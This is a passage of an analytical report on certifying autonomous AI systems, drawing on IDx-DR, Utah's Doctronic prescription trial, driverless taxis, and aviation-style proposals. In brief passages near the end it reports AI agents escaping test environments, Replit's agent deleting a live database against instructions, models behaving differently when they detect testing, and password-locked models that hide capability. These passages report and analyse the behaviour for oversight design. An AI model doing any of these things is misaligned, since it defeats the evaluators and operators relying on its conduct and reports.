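A few authorities outside aviation have let software diagnose eye disease, renew prescriptions or drive taxis without a professional approving each decision, or have agreed to do so once the software passes a trial. None of this software is a general-purpose agent, but each authority had to decide what evidence could replace a professional's approval.

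### IDx-DR: a diagnosis without a clinician

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and patients often notice nothing until they start to lose their sight. An eye specialist normally checks for the damage. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's retinas. The software then recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018).

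The decision rested on one trial, which Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and his colleagues described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. To establish the correct diagnoses, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a scan of each retina, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them. The researchers decided in advance that the system had to detect more than 85 percent of people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5 percent of the others (its specificity). It detected 87.2 percent and cleared 90.7 percent.

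The sensitivity figure is based on only 198 people who had the disease, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 81.8 to 91.2 percent. The system beat the 85 percent threshold, but the trial doesn't rule out a true sensitivity below it.

About 24 percent of the participants had more than mild disease. In 1,000 similar patients, the system would detect about 208 of the 238 with the disease and miss 30. It would also refer about 71 healthy patients by mistake. A specialist can correct those 71 referrals, but the 30 missed patients have no fallback until their next screening a year later. That is better than no screening, and the disease usually progresses slowly. But a patient who ignores blurred vision because of a clear result could be worse off.

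The system could not get usable images from 3.9 percent of participants. A later version therefore has a third possible result, "insufficient quality" (Innolitics, *IDx-DR v2.3*). Staff can retake the photographs, if needed after widening the pupils with drops, and refer anyone they still can't photograph. Giving no result is a good safe state here, because the patient only has to see a specialist, as they would have without the software.

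The authorisation covers only one camera model and only adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinics should not use the system on pregnant patients or on people with symptoms such as persistent loss of vision. The system does not screen for glaucoma, so a clear result does not mean the eyes are healthy.

### What later studies found

In 2019, Frank Verbraak and colleagues published a study of a European version in Dutch primary care. It detected every case of sight-threatening disease but only 79.4 percent of more-than-mild cases, below the FDA trial's threshold. Its specificity was higher, at 93.8 percent. Differences in the patients, the grading and the software version could explain the gap, but a buyer should not assume that the 87 percent sensitivity holds everywhere.

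The clearest benefit is that more people get screened. In the ACCESS trial, Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned young people with diabetes to be screened by the AI during a clinic visit or referred to a specialist as usual. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, all of those offered the AI completed screening, compared with about 22 percent of the others. The participants were younger than the authorised age group. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, a 2023 paper on the system, now called LumineticsCore, explains that it gives the result during the visit without a specialist or remote reading service.

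Clinics learn much less about accuracy from ordinary use. Specialists see the patients the system refers, so they notice false alarms. They don't normally examine the patients it clears, so a missed case may come to light only years later. A regulator would need to have specialists examine a random sample of cleared patients to find out how often the system misses cases.

The evidence required for a change has depended on what changed. To support version 2.3, the company ran the new software on stored images from 850 participants in the original trial, and its sensitivity was 87.69 percent. Reusing images costs little and allows a direct comparison with the old version, provided that the developers did not tune the software on them. When the company adapted the system to a handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye, old photographs could not show how well the new camera worked, so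 the company enrolled new patients at eight clinics in 2023. The FDA advised on the design, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. A competitor has since reported three trials with more than 1,200 patients in Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

The maker accepts liability for the system by contract. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls this arrangement "innovative but exceptional". It makes sense, because a family doctor who cannot read a retinal image cannot check the result. According to the review, the maker reports that over 1,000 clinics use the system.

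### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

A 2024 Utah law lets the state suspend particular rules while a company tests an AI product. The state used the law to let Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions with an AI system. State law otherwise reserves that decision for licensed professionals. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, both sides signed it in October 2025. The agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more months.

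A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their current medicine.
2. The software checks a national prescription database, Surescripts. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. It asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
4. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it sends the pharmacy a 30-, 60- or 90-day prescription labelled as coming from an AI. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, a doctor decides.

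Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point. The software may not start a new drug or change a dose.

Doctronic's list contains about 190 drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory tests. But the same memorandum, written in May 2026, proposed requiring laboratory results for blood thinners such as apixaban and for the diuretic chlorthalidone, both still on the list. It also proposed removing flecainide, which controls heart rhythm. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch and removed several drugs, but members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised the remaining problems in public after the trial had begun. This is a good reason to consult the boards before a trial starts.

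### Three phases without a pass mark

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal afterwards. After that, they check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Doctronic's founders have given different numbers. In *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, they told Nolan (2026) that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug. That would be much stricter than reviewing 250 patients in total, because a fault in handling blood thinners might not appear if most of those patients took blood pressure drugs. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (August 2026), the second phase involves checking only 10 percent of cases, which would be weaker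 than the agreement.

By the rule of three, 250 patients without a harmful renewal would put an upper bound of 1.2 percent on the rate of harm. If all 1,250 patients avoided harm, the bound would fall to 0.24 percent. Doctronic has said that tens of thousands of people could use the system in its first year. Among 30,000 patients, a rate of 0.24 percent would mean 72 people harmed. The third phase would also find rare errors slowly. If the software made a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 1,000 and doctors checked 5 percent of renewals, they would examine, on average, one such mistake for every 20,000 renewals, and they might not recognise it.

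The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no level that the results must reach. The IDx-DR trial, by contrast, set its thresholds before anyone saw the results. Utah officials say the company must show "consistent safety" before moving to the second phase, which leaves them free to decide afterwards whether a result is good enough.

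The evidence available at the start came from a different task. Doctronic had compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations, and the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 percent of them and its treatment plan in 99.2 percent. The study impressed Utah's Commerce Department, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). But choosing a treatment for a new complaint is different from noticing that a patient should stop a drug they have taken for years.

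### What the doctors' reviews showed

The first five months of results on renewals were less impressive. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases.

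The 97 percent figure is biased upwards. A second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on the information that the AI had gathered. If it had failed to ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, they might have approved the renewal too. The state has begun an independent review, which should include cases that the first doctor approved.

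At these rates, the software recommended renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, including about 22 that neither doctor considered appropriate on the information available. Those 22 might have gone to a pharmacy in the third phase. Not all would have caused harm, since a doctor may only have wanted a recent blood pressure reading. The software passed the other 280 requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought about 87 of those referrals were too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could adjust the system to approve more. That would save doctors' time, but the company would need new evidence about the extra approvals.

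The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. It also said outside testers had found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system. The office considered harm to typical users unlikely, and said separate hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled drugs.

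The trial was still in its first phase in August. A doctor approves each renewal until the second phase begins, so the results show how the AI works with that check in place. When Fortune reported in January that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required", it was describing the plan.

### The dispute over safety and liability

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its members argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects or need a different dose. They said automatic renewals could leave people on unsuitable drugs for months or years.

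State officials refused to suspend the trial the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They pointed out that doctors were reviewing every renewal, that the company reported monthly, and that the state could cancel the trial. These were sound reasons not to suspend the first phase, but they did not answer the board's objection to the third, in which most patients would get renewals without a doctor's review. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

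The May memorandum offered a better defence, comparing the AI with how renewals work now. Doctors often approve them in batches with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's permission. People who can't get their medicine are also at risk. The comparison is fair, but the memorandum acknowledges its limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them, while the AI has a dispensing record and the patient's answers. Missing test results also matter most in long-term illness, which is what the trial covers.

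The state considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record, but by one national estimate as many as a quarter of adults have no regular doctor. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and that it record why any patient declines. This keeps the service open to the people who may need it most, but the evidence about those patients is weaker.

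The American College of Physicians (2026) objected in June that agreement with doctors does not by itself establish safety. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence, including on whether the software misses important problems, before any prescriptions were renewed without a doctor's approval. It also warned that doctors may trust the AI's recommendations too readily. Utah could check for this by planting unsafe renewals, as a company could by planting invoices.

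Nobody yet knows who would be liable for a harmful renewal. Doctronic carries a malpractice policy that covers the AI, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue. But the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The agreement also shields a doctor from state discipline for merely being the named prescriber. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not decided whether the company takes on the doctor's usual responsibility.

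The FDA's role is also unsettled. Doctronic treats its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, whereas IDx-DR went through the FDA as a medical device. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought FDA permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A company's choice of legal category can therefore determine whether it needs a formal trial before launch.

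Utah added three more trials in October 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In one, AI issues first prescriptions for acne, a harder decision than a renewal because the patient has no history of tolerating the drug. The other two cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state also brought in outside evaluators.

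### Driverless taxis in California

California approves driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

In June 2022, the commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco. The company could use up to 30 cars between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., but they could not exceed 30 miles per hour or operate in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides across the city at all hours, although the fire department had complained that driverless cars were obstructing its crews. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its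 fleet.

Neither state agency gave the cars anything like an aircraft type certificate. US carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal agency approves driving software before use. For public use, California required companies to certify that they had tested the cars and judged them safe. The evidence behind the permits came mainly from the companies' own road testing.

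The rules also required $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover, a link to remote staff, and the ability to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a failure, usually by stopping. Waymo's remote staff respond to requests from a car's software and can suggest a route, but they don't normally drive the car. If the car can't continue, its own software has to bring it to a stop.

A stopped driverless car can endanger other people. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars blocked some junctions. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many cars did this at once that the replies were delayed. Waymo suspended its service and later changed the software so that its cars would need confirmation less often.

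### Comparing crashes with human drivers

Staged release eventually produced evidence that nobody had when California issued the first permits. In 2024, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving. Waymo's cars were in 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, about 80 percent fewer than the 2.8 for human drivers. The count included crashes that other drivers caused.

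A second peer-reviewed study, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles up to January of that year. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, although the 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 39 to 99 percent. At junctions, they had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles. Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 types of crash studied.

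The comparison group was human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. This group is right for judging whether the streets became safer, but a sober professional in a new car would be a harder standard. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re came closer to that standard in 2024 by comparing insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had about 90 percent fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models. Claims are also useful because they depend partly on who was at fault.

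Waymo employees wrote or helped to write all three studies, and Waymo supplied the mileage. The crash studies raised the injury rate for human drivers to account for crashes not reported to the police, which is reasonable but makes Waymo look better. Even so, the gap between Waymo and human drivers is too large for these choices to explain all of it. The results cover Waymo's cars on ordinary streets in a few mostly warm cities, so they don't show how safe another company's software is or how well Waymo's cars handle snow.

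Deaths are too rare for this distance to show how the death rate of driverless cars compares with that of human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no worse than American drivers. The figure comes from applying the rule of three to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

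### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and carried out its fallback, which was to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Staying put would have been the safe action, but the car did not detect that she was underneath.

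The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, declaring the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended at the first stop, and the agency learned about the dragging from another authority. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video to regulators, but connection problems had interrupted it in some meetings. The employees knew about the dragging but didn't mention it, expecting the video to "speak for itself".

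Cruise's written reports to the federal road safety agency also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. It then admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report, and it paid another $500,000. It also settled with the injured woman for a reported $8 million to $12 million. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

The accident revealed a dangerous fault, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix it. The incomplete reports did more lasting damage, because California's permits depended on what companies told the state about their own tests and crashes. The crash comparisons also depend on company reports, which companies must send to the federal agency. A regulator can reduce this dependence by getting the raw recordings directly after every serious incident, before the company prepares its own account.

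### Where a general-purpose agent differs

| | IDx-DR | Doctronic | Driverless taxis in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind the first approval | A clinical trial with preset thresholds | A company study of another task, and expert review of the plan | The companies' own road tests |
| Fallback | Referral to an eye specialist | A doctor working for the company | An automatic stop, with advice from remote staff |
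| Who is liable | The maker, by contract | Unsettled, though the company has insurance | Usually the company, if its car is at fault |

Each system does one kind of work, so outsiders can measure its performance. A specialist can establish whether a patient has retinopathy, and a crash leaves damage. It is harder to establish whether a prescription renewal was right, so Utah's figures are harder to interpret. A general-purpose agent would make many decisions that are similarly hard to judge, such as whether to sign a contract, because experts disagree and the outcome may take years to appear.

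The authorities could also expand each approval while the task stayed the same. California could add hours, streets and cars, and Utah can move from 250 patients to 1,250. With a general-purpose agent, the next step might be a new task. If the same model renewed prescriptions and paid a company's suppliers, doctors who reviewed 250 renewals would learn almost nothing about how it handles payments. An authority could restart the count for each task, much as IDx-DR's maker ran a new trial for a new camera. That is practical for a few valuable tasks, but the agent would be approved only for those, however many others it could do.

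Refusing a case would also be harder for the agent. IDx-DR only has to detect a poor photograph, and Doctronic's software can compare a request with a list of permitted drugs. An agent with a broad instruction, such as "manage our suppliers", has to work out whether an unusual request falls within its approved work. If it wrongly accepts the request, the case never reaches the person meant to be the fallback.

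## Proposals to certify AI agents as aircraft are certified

IDx-DR, Doctronic and California's driverless taxis each went through an approval process designed for one kind of work. Some researchers want a general certification system for AI that borrows much from aviation. They disagree about whether a regulator should certify the model itself, how much an agent does without asking, the developer's argument that a system is safe, or the written instructions that the agent follows.

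### A type certificate for a model

*Certified Safe* (2024) contains the most detailed plan. It proposes approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has examined the evidence and agreed. The regulator would be a new US agency that follows the FAA's procedure for type certificates. A model would go through five stages and would need the agency's approval to move from one to the next:

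1. Planning: the company reports how much computation it will use for training. Only models above 10²⁶ operations go further, a threshold that no model had reached in 2024.
2. Before training: the company applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model and its data, predicts how capable the model will be at set points during training, and shows that its data centres can resist theft.
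3. Training: the company tests saved copies of the model against the predictions. If the model is much more capable than expected, the agency can demand tighter security or pause the training. Meanwhile, the two sides write a certification basis, which lists every requirement the model must meet, and agree on tests for each one.
4. Showing compliance: the company runs the tests and argues that the results satisfy each requirement. The agency repeats a sample of them, preferably without revealing in advance which ones.
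5. Deployment: the agency issues a card that states where and how the company may use the model. Periodic tests, incident reports and inspections continue while the model is in use.

The certification basis comes directly from the FAA, whose standard rules are precise enough to test. For example, an airliner with two engines must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent from 400 feet upward after take-off. When a design has unusual features, the FAA adds special conditions, and the Airbus A380 needed 32 of them. A model that could browse the internet by itself might need a special condition about obeying websites' rules for automated visitors.

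Requiring permission before training goes further than a type certificate, which covers a finished design. The earlier requirement addresses the risk that someone could steal a model or use it inside the company before its release. The agents that escaped from test environments in 2026 strengthen the case for it, because a rule that applied only at release would not have covered them.

*Certified Safe* rates the difficulties of its own plan, and the most serious is writing a list of requirements complete enough that any model that meets them all is safe. The computation threshold is also a weak point. Better training methods let later models do more with less computation, so a threshold that covers the dangerous models one year may miss them a few years later. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed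 it.

Agents pose a further problem because the plan certifies the model rather than the products that companies build with it. A model that can spend $200 a day poses much less risk than the same model with access to a company's whole bank account. The deployment card could restrict such uses, but the agency would then have to examine each combination of tools and permissions, which is much more work than examining one model.

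### A certificate for autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead bases its five levels on the user's role. It treats autonomy as the developer's choice, since even a very capable agent can stop and ask before every action. The table applies the levels to a payment agent.

| Level | User's role | How a payment agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the accountant asks |
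| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work, and the accountant can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Does the work and asks for advice, but the accountant may be unable to take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or a payment needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | Pays without asking, while the accountant can only read the logs and switch it off |

An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates with a particular model, set of tools and working environment. To get one, the developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, it would have to renew the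 certificate, though a minor change could get a faster review.

The closest equivalent in aviation is the minimum crew listed on an aircraft's type certificate, such as the two pilots that the Cessna Citation's certificate required. A buyer could learn from an AI agent's certificate which human is still involved and what that person can do. Even level 5 includes an off switch, so the scale doesn't cover an agent that nobody can stop.

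The certificate would not show whether the agent does its work well. It also depends on a level 4 agent being able to tell which payments are important enough to need approval, and Feng and colleagues list whether agents can do this as an open question.

The proposed test is also flawed because it measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much it asks for. The tester first runs the agent without help and rates it level 5 if it completes enough tasks. Otherwise, the tester adds help until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. An agent that never asks for help and often pays the wrong supplier would need a lot of help to pass, so the test could give it a low level of autonomy, even though this is exactly the agent a regulator would want to catch. It would be better to count how often the agent acts when it should have asked, and safer still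 to have the bank refuse large payments that the accountant hasn't approved.

### Safety cases and what other industries learned

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer usually writes it, and someone independent reviews it before the regulator or the company's leaders decide. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into an objective, an argument, the evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. The developer must explain why the test results show that the system is safe, rather than only list the tests completed.

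For a payment agent with a cap of $2,000 a day and weekly checks by an accountant, the objective might be an average loss of no more than $14 a day. The developer could argue that no fault can cost more than $14,000 and that faults occur less than once in 1,000 days. The evidence would include a proof that the program enforcing the cap works, the agent's trial record and the accountant's results on planted invoices. If the accountant missed half of the planted invoices, some losses would continue for more than a week, and the argument would fail. The main advantage of a safety case is that it connects each piece of evidence to a claim, so a reviewer can see which claims have no support.

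Buhl and colleagues' example for a general-purpose model is much harder to support. Its objective is a chance of less than one in 10 million per year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. No test could measure a rate that low, so the example relies on the model not being capable enough to cause such an event. That argument gets weaker as models improve, and developers would then have to show that their safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

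Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question whether following design rules was enough, and safety cases then spread. The best-known of these accidents was the 1988 explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that offshore operators submit safety cases to the regulator. This made the companies responsible for finding the hazards on their own platforms, which they knew better than any inspector.

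In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had missed the main dangers and left many hazards unresolved, and the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer whose agent had worked well for a year could easily make the same mistake. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to encourage their writers to look for danger.

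Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners believe safety cases work, but that there is little empirical evidence about whether they do. They compare safety cases with fixed rules, which are easier to enforce consistently but can go out of date. Safety cases let a developer use whatever method suits its system, but two reviewers may disagree about the same argument, and the public may never see it. For agents, a regulator could use both, with a fixed rule for something as simple as a spending limit and a safety case for the claim that an agent recognises false invoices.

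### Certifying the instructions

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, argues that aviation's software rules work for the documents that govern AI systems, though not for the systems themselves. These documents include company policies and system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Nobody can trace requirements through a neural network, as the aviation software standard DO-178C requires, but a system prompt is ordinary text, so an inspector can check whether it is complete before the agent starts work.

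Zietsman takes three requirements from aviation. Each instruction must come with a way to check that the agent follows it. The document must state what evidence would be sufficient. It must also state when the document itself stops being valid. This third requirement comes from DO-330, the standard for tools used to develop aircraft software. When such a tool changes, the company must requalify it, at least in part. If only the environment the tool runs in changes, the company must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one.

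A payment agent's instructions might require it to "check new suppliers". To meet these demands, the company would have to specify what the check involves, what record it leaves and who reviews that record. It would also have to review the instructions after changing its bank or the model.

Zietsman had AI models score 34 such documents. On five criteria, 37 percent of the documents scored less than half marks. After he added two more, internal consistency and a stated expiry condition, 94 percent did. Much of the increase comes from the scoring, because every document scored zero on expiry. A document that had earned exactly half marks on the first five criteria therefore needed a perfect consistency score to stay at half. The zeros on expiry are more informative, because it is fairly easy to check whether a document states an expiry condition. Zietsman designed the scoring system himself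 and acknowledges that this makes the result circular. He has no data on whether agents with low-scoring documents fail more often.

The comparison's main weakness is that it leaves out what makes aviation's requirements useful, which is that an inspector can trace a written requirement to the code that carries it out. With an agent, a complete document shows only what the company asked for. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, and better instructions might not have stopped it. Zietsman accepts that a document can't control an agent, and claims only that a good one specifies when people should review it. That claim is right, and companies should add expiry conditions, but doing so falls far short of certification.

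He also concedes too much when he says that aviation's requirements can't apply to the AI system because AI models are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Aviation already deals with parts that fail at random, such as motors. And even if a model always gave the same answer, nobody could trace that answer to a requirement. DO-178C fails because it relies on this kind of tracing. Containment, failure tests and the rule against catastrophic single failures don't rely on it, so a regulator can apply them to the whole system.

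### Where the comparison with aircraft is weak

Researchers disagree about how far to take such comparisons. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe one group that would apply the controls of other dangerous industries to AI with minor changes, and another that would choose a different tool for each kind of harm. The paper favours the second approach. It also cites research which found that hazard analysis methods from aviation and medical devices reveal problems in machine learning systems, but that developers still need to monitor the systems after release.

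Critics of the aviation model often begin by objecting that AI lacks agreed technical standards. The FAA can ask for a climb gradient of 1.2 percent because engineers know how that number relates to safety. AI researchers have no comparable numbers, and *Certified Safe* notes that models reach top scores on most benchmarks within a few years, after which the scores no longer distinguish between them. Defenders reply that aviation also began without agreed standards. The United States issued its first type certificate in 1927, before most of today's rules existed, and the FAA still writes criteria for individual designs, as it did for the Wingcopter.

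The reply shows that a regulator can start without standards. But many aviation rules came from fatal crashes, and the FAA could accept the risk of experimenting with small drones because nobody is on board. Case-by-case approval should therefore start with AI agents whose mistakes are small and reversible.

An aircraft also has a limited job. Defenders of these proposals can answer that a regulator could approve a general-purpose agent for one use at a time, with a concept of operations for each. This works for a task such as paying suppliers, but it gives up much of what makes a general-purpose agent attractive.

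The need for a stable design is harder to meet. *Certified Safe* assumed a new generation of models every one to two years, and proposed saving time by having the company and the agency plan the tests while the model trained. By late 2026, developers were replacing some models within weeks, so a three-month review could end after the model had been replaced. One possible answer is the FDA's approach to AI medical devices, which Zietsman describes. The FDA lets the maker define in advance which changes it will make and what level of performance would trigger a new submission. A similar plan could cover adjustments to an agent's instructions. It would not work for a new model, because the developer can't predict which abilities will change.

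Aircraft certification also assumes that the examiner can inspect everything. FAA pilots fly new aircraft themselves, and *Certified Safe* would give its agency "white-box" access, meaning access to the model's parameters as well as its answers. The agency could then repeat any test the developer had run. But parameters are much less informative than an aircraft's drawings, because nobody can tell from reading them how the model will treat a false invoice. The agency would also have to confirm that the company was using the model it had submitted, and the plan relies partly on whistleblowers for this. At Volkswagen, an employee defied his supervisors and told regulators about the emissions-cheating software.

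The most serious difference from aircraft is that some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, and there is evidence that they then behave differently. Developers could also cheat, since researchers have shown how to make a "password-locked" model, which imitates a weaker one unless the user enters a password. Keeping the tests secret would make it harder for developers to train a model to pass them, but the model could still recognise that it was being tested.

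Defenders could point out that aviation also examines pilots, who know when they are being tested. Airlines therefore record flights and observe crews during ordinary work, and companies should do both with agents. But examiners have reasons to expect a pilot to behave similarly after the test, since a bad landing endangers the pilot too and can end their career, and they have no comparable reasons with an AI model.

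A better reply is to rely on safeguards that work even if the agent was pretending during the tests, such as a spending limit enforced by a separate program. For decisions within that limit, the regulator would still depend on the agent's behaviour.

### What happened when manufacturers did the examining

Feng and colleagues suggest having the evidence examined by government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR, which tests AI models, or private companies. Governments have the authority, but the companies that build the models have most of the expertise. The FAA has the same problem with aircraft, so it has delegated much of the work to manufacturers.

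Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization programme, an approved manufacturer has a unit of its own employees check designs and approve many items on the agency's behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA could never hire enough specialists to replace them. But the manufacturer pays them and may lose money when they withhold approval. In a 2016 survey of these employees at Boeing, published by a House of Representatives committee that investigated the 737 MAX, 39 percent said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

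In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over who does this work and introduced penalties for managers who interfere. In 2024, a panel of experts found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs. By then, the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. In September 2025, it returned part of that work, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This is sensible because the FAA's inspectors stay in practice and can compare their findings with Boeing's.

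The 737 MAX's certification had problems besides delegation. *Certified Safe* recounts that in 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA itself to exempt the plane from a requirement on crew alerts. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the agency.

The plan's main evidence for copying the FAA is a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, which it credits to the FAA's process. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died in the two 737 MAX crashes, because those happened abroad, although the FAA had certified the aircraft.

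If AI companies examined their own models in this way, the conflict of interest could be worse, because many employees own shares whose value depends on the next release. A regulator could still delegate simple, repeatable tests, as long as it chose the tests and made the final decision itself.

### The White House accord

The United States is instead asking AI companies to hire outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the companies accepted in December:

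- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline before anyone had audited anything. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the auditors are due a month before the standards. The companies will write those standards themselves, and a company that sets itself an easy standard can pass an honest audit. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

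The auditors' competence is another concern. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is a good one, although her company sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements. The FAA decides which manufacturers may approve parts of their own designs and can withdraw that permission. Companies with this authority can still do their checks badly, as the Citation exemption showed. A public body should likewise decide who may audit AI companies, examine a sample of the audits and remove auditors who do poor work.

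### What an auditor could use as a standard

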